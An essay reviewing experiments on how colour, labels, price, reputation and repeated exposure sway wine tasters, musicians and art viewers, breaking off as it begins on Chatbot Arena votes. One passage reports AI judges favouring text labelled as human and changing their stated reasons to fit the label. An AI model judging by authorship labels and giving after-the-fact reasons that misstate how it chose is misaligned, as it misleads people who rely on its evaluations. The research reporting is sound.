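*The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) reports the best-known experiment, which was done in Bordeaux. The researchers began with four collections of tasting notes, one each from the American critic Robert Parker, two French publications and a French winemaker. Each collection contained between 2,000 and 7,000 notes. In all four, a program that groups words that tend to occur together first separated the words for red wines from the words for white wines, and the smells mostly matched the colour. In one French critic's notes, honey, lemon and grapefruit appeared only among the words for whites, while 87 per cent of the mentions of raspberry fell among the words for reds.

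Tasters may say red wines smell of red fruit because they do, or because they can see that the wine is red. An experiment tested this with 54 tasters in two sessions a week apart.

In the first session, each taster compared a white Bordeaux with a red one in clear glasses. The tasters listed words for the smells they noticed and marked which wine showed each smell more strongly. In the second session, they got their own lists back in alphabetical order, with no sign of which wine each word had described. Both glasses now held the same white wine, but the researchers had coloured one red with pigment from grapes. The tasters generally described the red-looking wine with the words they had used for the real red, and avoided the words they had used for the white.

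To check that the dye had no flavour, the researchers gave 50 other people six triangle tests each, in opaque glasses under red light. They picked the odd glass in 120 of the 300 tests, when guessing would give about 100. Morrot and colleagues treat this as no difference, but people who were only guessing would do that well in about one in a hundred experiments. The earlier formula for triangle tests implies that people detected the dye on roughly 10 per cent of trials. The dye was probably not perfectly neutral, but such a faint difference is unlikely to explain why tasters described a white wine as a red.

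### What the experiment did not show

The tasters were undergraduates at the University of Bordeaux's Faculty of Oenology, where people study winemaking, so they probably knew more about wine than most drinkers but were not established professionals. Among popular accounts, Harpers' *Odour* (2008) calls them undergraduates, while Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive* calls them experts. The study's "experts" were the four people who wrote the tasting notes, and nobody gave them any dyed wine.

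The experimenters never asked the students whether the second glass really held red wine, and the students had no reason to suspect a trick. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experts can't tell red wine from white, though this is a common claim. HunterLab's *Spectrophotometric analysis of wine color can enhance sensory perception* makes it about people who have devoted their careers to wine.

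In other tests, Morrot and colleagues asked people to smell a wine they could not see and say whether it was red or white. About 70 per cent of the answers were right, against 50 per cent for guessing. Ballester and colleagues asked experts and novices to sort wines in dark glasses, and they also recognised the reds and whites. Their paper, *The odor of colors*, also reports that a trained panel freely sorted the same 18 wines by similarity of smell and again separated red from white. The panel described the whites by naming yellow or orange things and the reds by naming dark ones, so the link between colour and smell in tasting notes may be partly real.

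The Bordeaux method may also exaggerate the effect of colour. The students had to assign each word to one of two glasses of the same wine. Someone who smelled a little raspberry in both glasses, or in neither, had only the colour to go on and would naturally choose the red one. Even a very small effect of colour could therefore decide most of the choices.

Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, replaced the forced choice with ratings of how strong each smell was in a white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red. Tasters found red-wine smells stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed white, so the effect of colour does not depend on the forced choice. In black glasses, tasters also noticed some red-wine smells in the white wine, though less strongly than in the red.

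### Professionals and black glasses

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, tested 29 people in New Zealand with a better claim to expertise. Fourteen were winemakers or grape growers, and the rest were judges, critics, wine sellers and connoisseurs. Each expert smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each. They then rated 16 glasses on all four words by marking a line from "absent" to "extreme".

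The experts rated a Chardonnay, the same Chardonnay dyed a deeper gold to look older, the same Chardonnay dyed red, and a Pinot Noir. Each wine appeared twice in clear glasses and twice in opaque ones, so the researchers could compare each expert's ratings when the colour was visible and when it was hidden.

The red dye misled the experts to some extent. They rated the dyed wine higher on the words they use for white wine when they could not see it. But they could still distinguish it, so the colour shifted their ratings without overriding the smell. The gold dye had no clear effect. Parr and colleagues suggest that a deeper gold may lead tasters to expect more butter and oak but less fresh fruit, and that these changes cancelled each other out.

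The researchers then repeated the experiment with 23 social drinkers, predicting that the colour would mislead them less because they knew less about wine. The colour had no significant effect on how well their words fitted the wines. But the drinkers found the task so hard that some needed extra time, and they used a narrower part of the scale. With fewer people and less certain ratings, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the experts'. Better evidence for the prediction comes from a 1963 experiment by Pangborn and colleagues, cited by Parr and colleagues, in which adding colour to white wines changed experienced tasters' judgments of sweetness more than inexperienced drinkers'.

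Researchers at Oxford University served 168 novices and experts a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to match the rosé. Experienced tasters judged the dyed wine much more like the rosé than the white, and participants used red-fruit words for both pink wines. But they liked the dyed wine less than the other two and found it harder to describe than the real rosé. They may have noticed that something was wrong without working out what it was.

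Dyeing wine is an unusual trick, and red wines differ from whites in much more than colour. For *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, Nguyen and Durner (2024) used no dye and had a panel of experts rate 48 ordinary red and white wines from around the world, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. In black glasses, the experts found "white" aromas in red wines and "red" aromas in white wines. Once they could see the colour, they generally rated the reds lower and the whites higher for citrus, green fruit and stone fruit, and did the opposite for red fruit, dark fruit and oak. The black glasses always came first, so tiredness might have affected the second set of ratings, but it would not push the reds and whites in opposite directions.

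Three oak-aged Chardonnays also got high ratings for red and dark fruit in the black glasses. Nguyen and Durner think the experts associated oak with red wine, guessed these wines were red, and then rated the aromas they expected a red wine to have. Hiding a wine's colour therefore doesn't completely remove its influence if tasters can guess the colour from something else.

### Why knowledge can mislead

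Colour usually predicts aroma. Red grapes give different smells from white ones, and Parr and colleagues note that experts may take a greenish tint in a young white wine as a sign of unripe fruit. A taster who knows this can combine what they smell with what they expect. A simple model treats the result as a weighted average:

perceived strength = w × smell + (1 − w) × expectation

The more reliable source should get more weight. If S is the typical error of the taster's sense of smell and E is the typical error of the expectation, the weight that makes the average most accurate is:

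w = (1/S²) / (1/S² + 1/E²)

Suppose that red wines usually score about 70 out of 100 for dark fruit, and that a white wine dyed red deserves only 20. Ines has compared hundreds of wines, so her expectation and her sense of smell each have a typical error of 10 points. She gives them equal weight and rates the dyed wine 45. A beginner's sense of smell has a typical error of 20 points, but his idea of what red wine should smell like is vaguer still, with an error of 40. He gives 80 per cent of the weight to the smell and rates the wine 30. His rating is closer to the correct score than Ines's, even though her sense of smell is more accurate.

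Ines's habit still helps her with nearly every other wine. When a red wine really is red, combining the two sources reduces her typical error from 10 points to about 7, while the beginner's falls only from 20 to about 18. The dye turns a reliable cue into a false one, and it misleads Ines more than the beginner because she has learned to trust that cue, so being fooled can be a sign of learning.

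The model assumes that the taster trusts the colour. When smell and colour conflict badly, a good taster should begin to doubt the colour, as the people who disliked the dyed rosé may have done. The model also doesn't explain at what stage colour changes the taster's judgement. Morrot and colleagues think that colour affects people while they are naming a smell. Twistel and colleagues think it directs attention to smells already in the wine, since many red-wine aromas also occur in whites. An experimenter could test the second explanation by asking tasters to rate an aroma that chemical analysis cannot detect in the wine. If the dye still raised the rating, attention alone could not explain it.

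The dyed-wine test is still a poor way to separate Ines from Robert. Robert has seen and smelled plenty of red wine at his friends' dinners, so he too has learned what to expect from the colour. If the dye fools both, we learn that they have experience with wine, but not what kind.

### One Bordeaux under two labels

Brochet also tested labels. In *Influence of the context on the perception of wine*, published in a wine-science journal in 1999, he and Morrot gave 57 French oenology students the same wine in two packages, one presenting it as ordinary table wine and the other as a *grand cru classé*, one of Bordeaux's officially ranked wines. Every student gave the two wines different marks, and 52 gave the supposed grand cru the higher mark.

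*Chemical Object Representation in the Field of Consciousness*, an essay Brochet entered for a prize, reports that the students tasted the same average red Bordeaux twice, a week apart. They used "good" 40 times when it was labelled a grand cru and 12 times when it was labelled a table wine. The counts for "weak" were 9 and 27, and for "woody" 28 and 2. "Woody" describes a particular smell, so the students did more than inflate their praise. Robert, who likes vanilla from oak barrels, might find more of it in any bottle with an expensive label.

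The evidence is too weak to establish Brochet and Morrot's conclusion that a taster cannot separate what the nose and tongue detect from the rest of the impression. The students were tasting for researchers at their own faculty and may have been reluctant to say they found a grand cru no better than table wine. No group tasted the wine without a label, so we cannot tell whether one label raised the marks or the other lowered them.

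The label was also informative. A ranked Bordeaux is usually better than a table wine, at least by the standards the students were learning, so the weighted average would lead a sensible taster to mark it higher. The experiment doesn't show how much higher the mark should be, because nobody estimated how much the label ought to count.

### Prices and origins

Price is a similar cue, because buyers often assume that better wine costs more. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) tested this assumption at 17 tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings of bad, okay, good or great to 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150. Neither the volunteers nor the people pouring knew which wine was in the glass.

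Volunteers without wine training liked the more expensive wines slightly less. The 12 per cent who had some training, such as a sommelier course, seemed to like them more. On a 100-point scale, a wine that cost ten times as much as another would score about 4 points lower with untrained tasters and 7 points higher with trained ones.

These differences are small compared with the disagreement between tasters, since price and training together explained only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. The result for trained tasters was not statistically significant at the usual level. About four-fifths of the ratings were for wines costing $6 to $15, so the study is better evidence about cheap wines than expensive ones.

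If trained people like expensive wine more without knowing the price, they may have learned to notice qualities that buyers pay for, or to like what critics like. Goldstein and colleagues cite research finding that Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux wines, so critics can influence both wine prices and the tastes of people who take wine courses. The researchers also leave open whether people acquire this preference or whether those with a different palate are more likely to take a course.

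Goldstein and colleagues cite two sets of triangle tests by Weil in which the wines differed about tenfold in price. About 40 per cent of people picked the odd glass, not much better than guessing. Those who noticed the difference were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the expensive one. For such drinkers, a high price would be an almost useless guide to enjoyment, so any extra enjoyment it produced would be conditioning by prestige.

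Ashton (2014), in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey*, tested the effect of a wine region's reputation. In blind tastings, neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed Californian red wines more than ones from New Jersey, which is much less famous for wine. In a third study, Ashton told tasters that some of the wines were from New Jersey but not which ones. Tasters gave lower enjoyment ratings to wines they believed came from New Jersey.

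If tasters guessed each wine's origin themselves, their opinion of the wine could have influenced the guess, since someone who disliked a glass might decide it came from New Jersey. But Bodington writes that judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were Californian, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. If experimenters did assign the origins that way, the judges' beliefs about origin must have caused the difference in ratings.

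### Before the first sip or after it

A label could change what people taste, or only what they are willing to say about it. Researchers can separate the two by varying when people learn the information. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lee and others (2006) added vinegar to beer. They told some people about the vinegar before they drank the beer and others after they drank it but before they rated it. People who knew beforehand gave significantly lower ratings. If the information had affected only what people were willing to say, both groups should have lowered their ratings equally.

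Plassmann and colleagues (2008) looked for a similar effect in the brain. According to Nautilus' *The Neuroscience of Wine*, they bought three Cabernet Sauvignons priced at $90, $35 and $5. People aged 21 to 30, who liked red wine and drank it occasionally, lay in a brain scanner and tasted what they believed were five different wines, each with a stated price. Goldstein and colleagues report that a higher stated price was associated with more pleasure, both in the tasters' own ratings and in their brain scans.

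Neither experiment was about experts, so they don't show that professionals experience a famous wine differently. But Lee's method would work well on professionals. If Ines and Robert each tasted one set of wines after seeing the labels and another before seeing them, an experimenter could find out how much of the label's effect comes from a change in the tasting experience and how much from revising their judgement afterwards.

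### Violins and silent pianists

Professional musicians have strong views about old Italian violins, some of which cost millions of dollars. Fritz and colleagues (2012) asked 21 experienced violinists to compare three new violins with three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù, while wearing goggles that hid which was which. The best-liked violin was new, and the least-liked was a Stradivari. Most players could not tell whether their own favourite was old or new. In 2014, the group let ten famous soloists try six old and six new violins for longer, partly in a concert hall. Six of the ten chose a new violin to replace their own on an imaginary tour, and as a group the soloists did no better than chance at telling old from new.

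These tests used too few instruments to show that new violins are generally better, since one excellent new violin could win most of the votes. But they do show that soloists, who can all hear and feel differences between violins, can't necessarily recognise a Stradivari. A soloist who loves a violin only after learning that it's a Stradivari is reacting to its reputation.

Tsay (2013) found that people could be swayed by sight when judging sound. She asked novices and professional musicians to guess the winners of classical music competitions from short recordings of the finalists. Both groups guessed better from silent video than from sound alone, although most people said sound would matter most.

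Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but argued that it supports only limited conclusions. It does not establish that musicians don't listen. The "right answer" in such a test is the decision of a jury that both saw and heard the players. If a pianist's gestures influenced the jury, silent video should help people predict its decision, whether or not the winner played best. The finalists in a major competition are also likely to be close in quality, so a few seconds of sound may not be enough to separate them.

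Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen (2017) told people they would hear different performances of the same piece, then played them the same recording each time, with notes that gave the performer more or less prestige. Three-quarters of the listeners believed they had heard different performances. This *repeated-recording illusion* resembles the result of Brochet's two-label test, but Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen also told listeners to expect a difference, and people who trust an experimenter will look for one.

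### Who wrote it

Writing has fewer physical cues than wine, but it usually comes with an author's name. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested whether people and AI models judge a passage differently when they think a human wrote it. The study used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of his versions in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version in each of those styles.

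The researchers gave 556 people and 13 language models pairs of passages and asked which one better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. The table shows how often each group chose the passage GPT-4 wrote.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
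|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The label affected the models' judgments about two and a half times as much as the people's, and all 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. The models were released in mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The people were not literary experts as a group, so their result is not evidence about critics.

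Part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's prestige, since the label named him. When Haverals and Martin replaced the labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" for the models, the effect was about as large, and "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human" gave a similar result. They did not repeat these tests with people, so we cannot tell how much of the 13.7 points comes from Queneau's name and how much from the idea of a human author.

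Without labels, the models chose the human and GPT-4 passages about equally often, and people slightly preferred GPT-4's. Authorship could be useful information if human writing were usually better, but in this set it was not. A judge who gave the label any weight would therefore have made worse choices on average, as measured by the judges' own blind preferences.

One of the styles, the lipogram, forbids the letter e, so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Queneau's translator never used the letter, while GPT-4 used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's failed version in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were correct, and in 23 of 36 when the labels credited it to a human. People moved the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These are small numbers, but the models' shift is hard to justify, because an author's name doesn't affect whether a text contains the letter e.

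The models also gave reasons for their choices, which the people did not have to do. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the researchers compared each model's verdicts on the same pair with correct and swapped labels. The verdict changed in about a third of 5,846 pairs, and the reasons usually changed with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when they were labelled as his, but found them excessive when they were labelled as an AI's. When a model used the same criterion to favour a different passage, at least 85 per cent of the changes favoured the passage labelled as human.

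Haverals and Martin warn that the models write their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not reveal how they chose. The same is true of the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings. The researchers suggest that models came to defer to human writing through their training texts and through training on human preferences, but they did not test this explanation.

People have reacted to such labels in other arts too. Haverals and Martin cite research in which listeners found the same composition less moving or skilful when they believed a machine had composed it, and people found a metaphor more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written it. Using the label may be fairer with a metaphor, because readers who know a poet chose the words have a reason to look for an intended meaning. Hume allowed for this when he said that a critic should know whom an orator was addressing.

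### When being swayed counts against a judge

Whether being swayed by a cue should count against a judge depends on how much evidence the cue gives about the thing they are judging. A wine's colour is good evidence of its likely aroma, so an expert misled by a hidden dye may be using good knowledge in an unfair test. Music in the tasting room gives no evidence about the wine, so a judge swayed by it has made a mistake, whatever they have learned. Bodington cites experiments in which music and the colour of the lighting changed the ratings of more than 3,000 novices, and others in which background music affected wine professionals too.

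Giving a useful cue too much weight is also a mistake. If grand crus are on average 3 points better than table wines, a taster who knows the label and adds a point or two is being sensible, while one who adds 10 is mostly rating the label. Experts may sometimes weigh cues better than other people do. Oberfeld et al. (2009) report that hearing the name of a colour affects how most people judge a drink's smell, but that experts seem to be unaffected. The name of a colour tells a taster less than the sight of the wine, so experts would be right to discount it.

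Being swayed by a price or a name can also be reasonable for a drinker but wrong for a judge. A shopper who already knows that a wine is expensive wants to learn something else from a competition. If the judges raise their scores because of the price, the shopper counts the price twice and thinks the judges have confirmed it. Competitions therefore have good reason to hide prices and names, even from judges who would use them intelligently.

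Marking a grand cru higher when its label is visible is weak evidence of conditioned preference, because nearly everyone does it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 in 100 people with cultivated taste would do so, and 98 in 100 people who like wine for its prestige. If an observer starts at even odds, a higher mark lowers the probability of cultivated taste only from 50 to 45 per cent, while giving the same mark with and without the label would raise it to 91 per cent.

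A better test would make the cue uninformative and tell the judges so. An experimenter could label glasses at random, explain this to Ines and Robert, and pour each wine several times under different labels. Ines might still be swayed a little, if Brochet and Morrot are right that tasters cannot completely separate the label from the taste. But if Robert scored the same wine 8 points higher whenever it had a famous label, even though he knew the labels were random, his liking would depend on the name.

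## Does repeated exposure make people like anything, or only what is good?

Randomly labelling the wines would show whether Robert loves Barolo for its name, but not whether a year of dinners has got him used to the flavour. To detect that habit, an experimenter has to track how liking changes with further exposure. Liking that comes from habit should grow whether the wine is good or bad. Ines has learned to taste what is wrong with a bad wine, so she should like it less the more of it she drinks. Psychologists and philosophers have run similar experiments with paintings. These show that exposure does not make people like everything more, but they have not yet shown that quality makes the difference.

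### What familiarity does

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc popularised the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity alone increases liking. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* lists his three kinds of evidence, which linked the frequency of words to how favourably people rate them, contact between people to attraction, and familiarity with music to liking for it. Experimenters have since found the effect with polygons and nonsense words, as the psychologist James Cutting notes in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003). Nonsense words have no quality that people could learn to perceive, so liking can rise without it.

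Repeated exposure can make people like things they don't remember seeing. The philosopher Bence Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, cites experiments in which people came to like things they had seen for less than a fifth of a second. But they do have to pay attention. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, and only those who had seen it as a rabbit later liked rabbits more. In another, repeated exposure did not make people like pictures they had ignored. People in the same surroundings may therefore become familiar with different things.

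Liking does not keep rising for ever. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves of liking against exposure from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises and later falls, in an inverted U. They found this shape for things people looked at but not for sounds, although at least one experiment did find it for realistic music that people listened to closely. The simplest curve of this kind is:

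change in liking = b × n − c × n²

Here n is the number of exposures, b is how fast liking rises at first, and c is how quickly the person tires of the thing. Liking peaks at n = b / (2c) and returns to its starting level after twice that many exposures.

The effect is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. The British Psychological Society describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces. The researchers suggested that people may hesitate to say whether they like someone based on a face, but not to say whether they like a song.

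### Impressionists in the library and the classroom

Cutting asked whether exposure helps maintain an artistic canon, the works a culture esteems. He started with the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' Impressionist pictures and left them to the French state when he died in 1894. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential painter of the older school, called them filth, and the state eventually accepted only 38.

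Cutting matched each of 66 pictures from the collection with another by the same painter, similar in style and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. He used the number of reproductions of each picture as a rough guide to how often people would have seen it.

Next, 166 students saw each pair for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked better. They chose the picture that books reproduced more often 59 per cent of the time. That is about 39 of the 66 pairs, compared with 33 by chance. Cutting says that many mere exposure effects are about this size. The students claimed to recognise fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures, and those who had taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who had not. Cutting repeated the comparison with other groups, using some or all of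 the pairs.

| Viewers | Pairs | Chose the more often reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 lecturers and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 students a year later | 25 | 58% |
| 63 children aged six to nine | 24 | 51% |
| 116 students who had seen the rarer pictures in class | 51 | 48% |

The library counts can't separate exposure from quality, because authors and curators may reproduce the better pictures more often. Cutting thinks the children's result helps here. If the often reproduced pictures were obviously better, the children might have favoured them despite having seen little Impressionist art, but they did not. Their choices still showed a pattern, since different age groups agreed quite closely and seemed to like brighter colours, as Hume would have expected of people who have seen few paintings.

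The classroom experiment is stronger evidence because Cutting controlled the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures he showed the students about a dozen paintings for two seconds each, without comment. By the end, he had shown the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the other once. When the students chose between them, they picked the often reproduced picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the first group, which saw the same pairs. The showings therefore changed a typical student's choice in about five of the 51 pairs. The two classes were two years apart, but a class in the year between had nearly the same preferences as the first, so a difference between classes is unlikely to explain the shift.

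Cutting inferred that exposure helps maintain the canon. Museums and publishers keep showing the same pictures, the public comes to like them, and the public's interest encourages museums and publishers to show them again. He also argued that a few slides in a lecture would not have changed people's choices if they had judged quality alone.

That argument works against the idea that people see quality at a glance, but not against the idea that they learn to see it. The philosopher Margaret Moore told The Daily Beacon, the University of Tennessee's student newspaper, that the students may have liked the pictures more because they were good and the students gradually noticed more of what was good in them. Four showings of two seconds leave little time for that. Still, every picture was by one of eight admired painters, so liking should rise whether the cause is exposure alone or a growing appreciation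 of quality. Distinguishing the two required an experiment with bad art.

### Kinkade and Millais

Moore and three other philosophers did this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013). They repeatedly showed groups of people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American who called himself the "Painter of Light". One reviewer had called Kinkade's work "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The researchers then asked how much the viewers liked the paintings.

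People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, a summary by Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) of their own study, says only that this did not happen with Millais. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes Matthew Kieran, who also worked on the study, as saying that people liked Millais's paintings more after exposure. In both accounts, exposure had different effects for the two painters, but only Kieran's implies that it made people like good art more.

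If exposure only conditioned people, liking should have risen for both painters. It fell for Kinkade, which is good evidence against the view that people grow to like whatever they see most. Meskin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. The fall in liking is not enough to establish this, because several things other than quality could have caused it.

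The most obvious problem with the experiment is that it used only one bad painter, Kinkade, and one good one, Millais. Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, objects that one bad painter cannot stand for all bad art. He asks for at least two bad painters with similar results and two good ones, all from the same period. Kinkade and Millais worked more than a century apart and differ in many ways besides merit. Adding participants or more of Kinkade's paintings would not fix this.

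Even two good painters and two bad ones would be a small sample. If their results had nothing to do with quality and came out in random order, the two bad painters would still show the two biggest falls in liking one time in six. With three painters on each side the chance is one in 20, and with four it is one in 70.

Reputation may also have influenced the ratings, if some participants already knew that critics respect Millais. Fame alone would raise his ratings at every level of exposure, so it would not explain why exposure affected the two painters' ratings differently. But repeated showings give people more chances to recognise a Millais, or to guess which pictures hang in museums, so the effect of prestige could grow with exposure.

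### Boredom and first impressions

People may also have tired of Kinkade's pictures sooner because there was less in them to look at. Suppose a plain picture and an intricate one have equal merit, and liking for both rises equally fast at first, with b at 0.4 points per showing. People tire quickly of the plain picture, with c at 0.1, and slowly of the intricate one, with c at 0.02. After five showings, liking for the plain picture has fallen by half a point and liking for the intricate one has risen by a point and a half. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that only the intricate picture was any good. After 25 showings, though, liking for the intricate picture would be 2.5 points below where it started.

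Some would deny that boredom and quality are rival explanations. Hume thought that florid, superficial beauty palls, and a picture that people tire of after five glances may be worse for that reason. But how intricate a picture is doesn't settle how good it is. To find out whether intricacy or quality matters, the experimenter needs to compare good and bad pictures that are equally intricate and follow liking over many showings.

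Exposure may also strengthen people's first reactions. Cutting cites an experiment by Brickman and colleagues (1972) on abstract paintings, in which liking rose with exposure if the first reaction was favourable and fell if it was not. *The Burtynsky effect* reports something similar for landscape photographs. Its title refers to Edward Burtynsky, a Canadian known for photographs of land changed by industry. People rated photographs that combined natural and human-made features lowest, especially if they had seen them before. Museums exhibit Burtynsky's work, so a fall in liking hardly shows that the photographs are bad. People may dislike looking at a damaged landscape, and dislike it more the second time.

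Meskin and colleagues argue that Kinkade's paintings were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean. The best check would be the ratings of people who had not seen the paintings before. If these people already disliked the paintings, the experiment may only show that exposure strengthens a first impression. The result would be more interesting if they rather liked them, because exposure would then have reversed that impression.

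### What critics saw when they were young

Nanay thinks the more important question is whether exposure to a style makes people like new examples of it, which neither experiment tested. Cutting and Meskin's group each tested people on the same pictures they had shown them, but people who love Impressionism also like Impressionist paintings they are seeing for the first time.

Nanay's example is film critics who trained in the 1960s and saw many films by directors such as Antonioni and Bergman. Many of them now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, who compose images in a similar way. Nanay suggests that they like these later films because they became familiar with that kind of composition when they were young. He adds that such exposure is rarely "mere", because a painting in a museum or an art book comes with the suggestion that it is good, so familiarity and prestige usually come together.

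People who believe that there are facts about aesthetic value often argue that, without such facts, it would be hard to explain why most of us agree that Mozart is better than Barry Manilow. Nanay replies that people could agree because they have heard similar music, and that Manilow's fans heard different music. He claims only that broad agreement doesn't prove that there are facts about aesthetic value, not that there are none.

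Cutting replied that he had never denied that quality matters, but had left it out because he did not know how to assess it. He counts exposure as only one of six mechanisms that form and maintain a canon, alongside early purchases by collectors and publicity from art historians. He also cited an experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) in which people who saw particular Chinese characters came to like them more and, to a smaller extent, other characters they had not seen. To test Nanay's idea on art, Cutting suggested showing people many landscapes by Sisley and then checking whether they like other Sisleys more, perhaps compared with Pissarro's.

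Nanay's account of the critics is plausible but untested, and it has an obvious rival. Someone who watches forty slow, carefully composed films may get used to them, but may also learn how to watch them and so notice what Kiarostami does well. In either case, the critic should like Kiarostami. A clumsy film with the same long takes and framing would help distinguish the two explanations, because a critic who had only formed a habit should enjoy it almost as much as a Kiarostami. Similarly, if Ines likes every bottle of Barolo, she has probably only become fond of the style.

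### Comparing the slopes

These objections suggest a better version of the experiment. The *slope* of liking is how much liking changes with each exposure:

slope = (liking after n exposures − liking without exposure) / n

The marker is the difference between two slopes:

slope gap = slope for better work − slope for worse work

Suppose five showings raise liking for the better set from 5.0 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale and lower it for the worse set from 5.0 to 4.5. Liking then changes by 0.12 points per showing for the better set and −0.10 for the worse set, a gap of 0.22. If exposure only conditions people, the gap should be about zero, apart from differences in how fast people tire of each set. The experimenter should calculate it at several numbers of showings, because at a single number liking can still be rising for one set while it is already falling for the other.

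Each person can also serve as their own comparison. The experimenter shows each person a different random half of the works, then asks them to rate the full set. This avoids comparing one year's class with another's, as Cutting had to do. Each half should include several artists, and participants should not know the artists' names.

The exposure should also come in two forms, because what people do while looking seems to matter. In one experiment with portraits, people who repeatedly evaluated them came to prefer the more challenging ones, but people who only saw them repeatedly did not. So one group should compare the works and say how they differ, as Ines did with her wines, while a matched group sees the same works equally often but does an unrelated task. Any difference in slope gap between the groups then comes from learning rather than exposure.

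The second group matters because the people in Meskin's experiment came to like Kinkade's paintings less after simply seeing them repeatedly. The earlier invented example assumed that only 5 in 100 people with a conditioned preference would tire of a poorly made wine. If repetition alone makes 30 in 100 tire of it, a fall in liking raises the probability of cultivated taste only to 57 per cent instead of 89.

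Some people with excellent taste will also show no fall in liking. If Ines gives a faulty wine one point out of ten on the first sip, her rating can't fall further, which is why the predictions at the beginning allowed for liking that stays low. The worse works should therefore be ones that people find pleasant at first.

### Deciding what is worse

The slope gap is informative only if the experimenter knows which works are worse without looking at the slopes. Meskin and colleagues came close to breaking this rule. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art in their follow-up experiments, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. They reasoned that they would have come to like the pictures less if the pictures were bad. They also proposed a decline in liking as a rough test of whether art is bad. Researchers who remove every bad picture that people come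 to like will find that people don't come to like bad pictures, whether or not that is true.

The simplest precaution is to write down the two lists before anyone sees the works repeatedly, and keep to them. Eloyan should have stayed in, and a rise in liking for his pictures would have counted either against the hypothesis or against the critics who thought them bad. Critics are the natural choice to draw up the lists, but Nanay's argument applies to them too, since they may have ranked Millais above Kinkade because they grew up with pictures like Millais's. It would be safer to use critics from separate traditions who sort the works without seeing the artists' names.

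A more direct method is to make a work worse on purpose. An experimenter could add a little vinegar to a wine, put wrong notes into a recording or delete a necessary scene from a story, and then compare how liking changes with repeated exposure to the damaged and undamaged versions. Both versions have the same author, period and style, and nearly the same complexity. Because any alteration might make a work seem odd, a third version should contain harmless changes of the same size. The method would work equally well on prose by people and by AI systems, because a planted contradiction is a fault in either.

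Planted faults also have a limit, because they test only fairly crude differences in quality. A listener can learn to hate a wrong note without learning anything about phrasing, and no single alteration would turn a Millais into a Kinkade. To judge differences like that one, the experimenter still has to rely on critics whose early exposure differed enough that their agreement is evidence of quality.

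## How does judging AI output change the judges?

Cutting's students saw each painting a handful of times, for a few seconds each. Many people have spent months comparing the answers of AI chatbots, while better chatbots kept appearing. They are *AI-shaped evaluators*, people or models whose standards were formed partly by AI output or AI feedback. There is good evidence that their standards change, but it is harder to tell whether they become better judges or only pickier ones.

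### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two language models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these votes to examine the common complaint that chatbots get worse over time. The complaint may be true, since companies do sometimes change the model behind a product's name. But people would also complain if the model stayed the same and their standards rose.

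To tell these apart, the researchers needed a *frozen reference*, an item or model version that stays unchanged, so any change in verdicts must come from something else. Many models on the site qualified, either because the company had published a dated version and promised not to alter it or because anyone could download the finished model. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 models because their names could refer to a changing product. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

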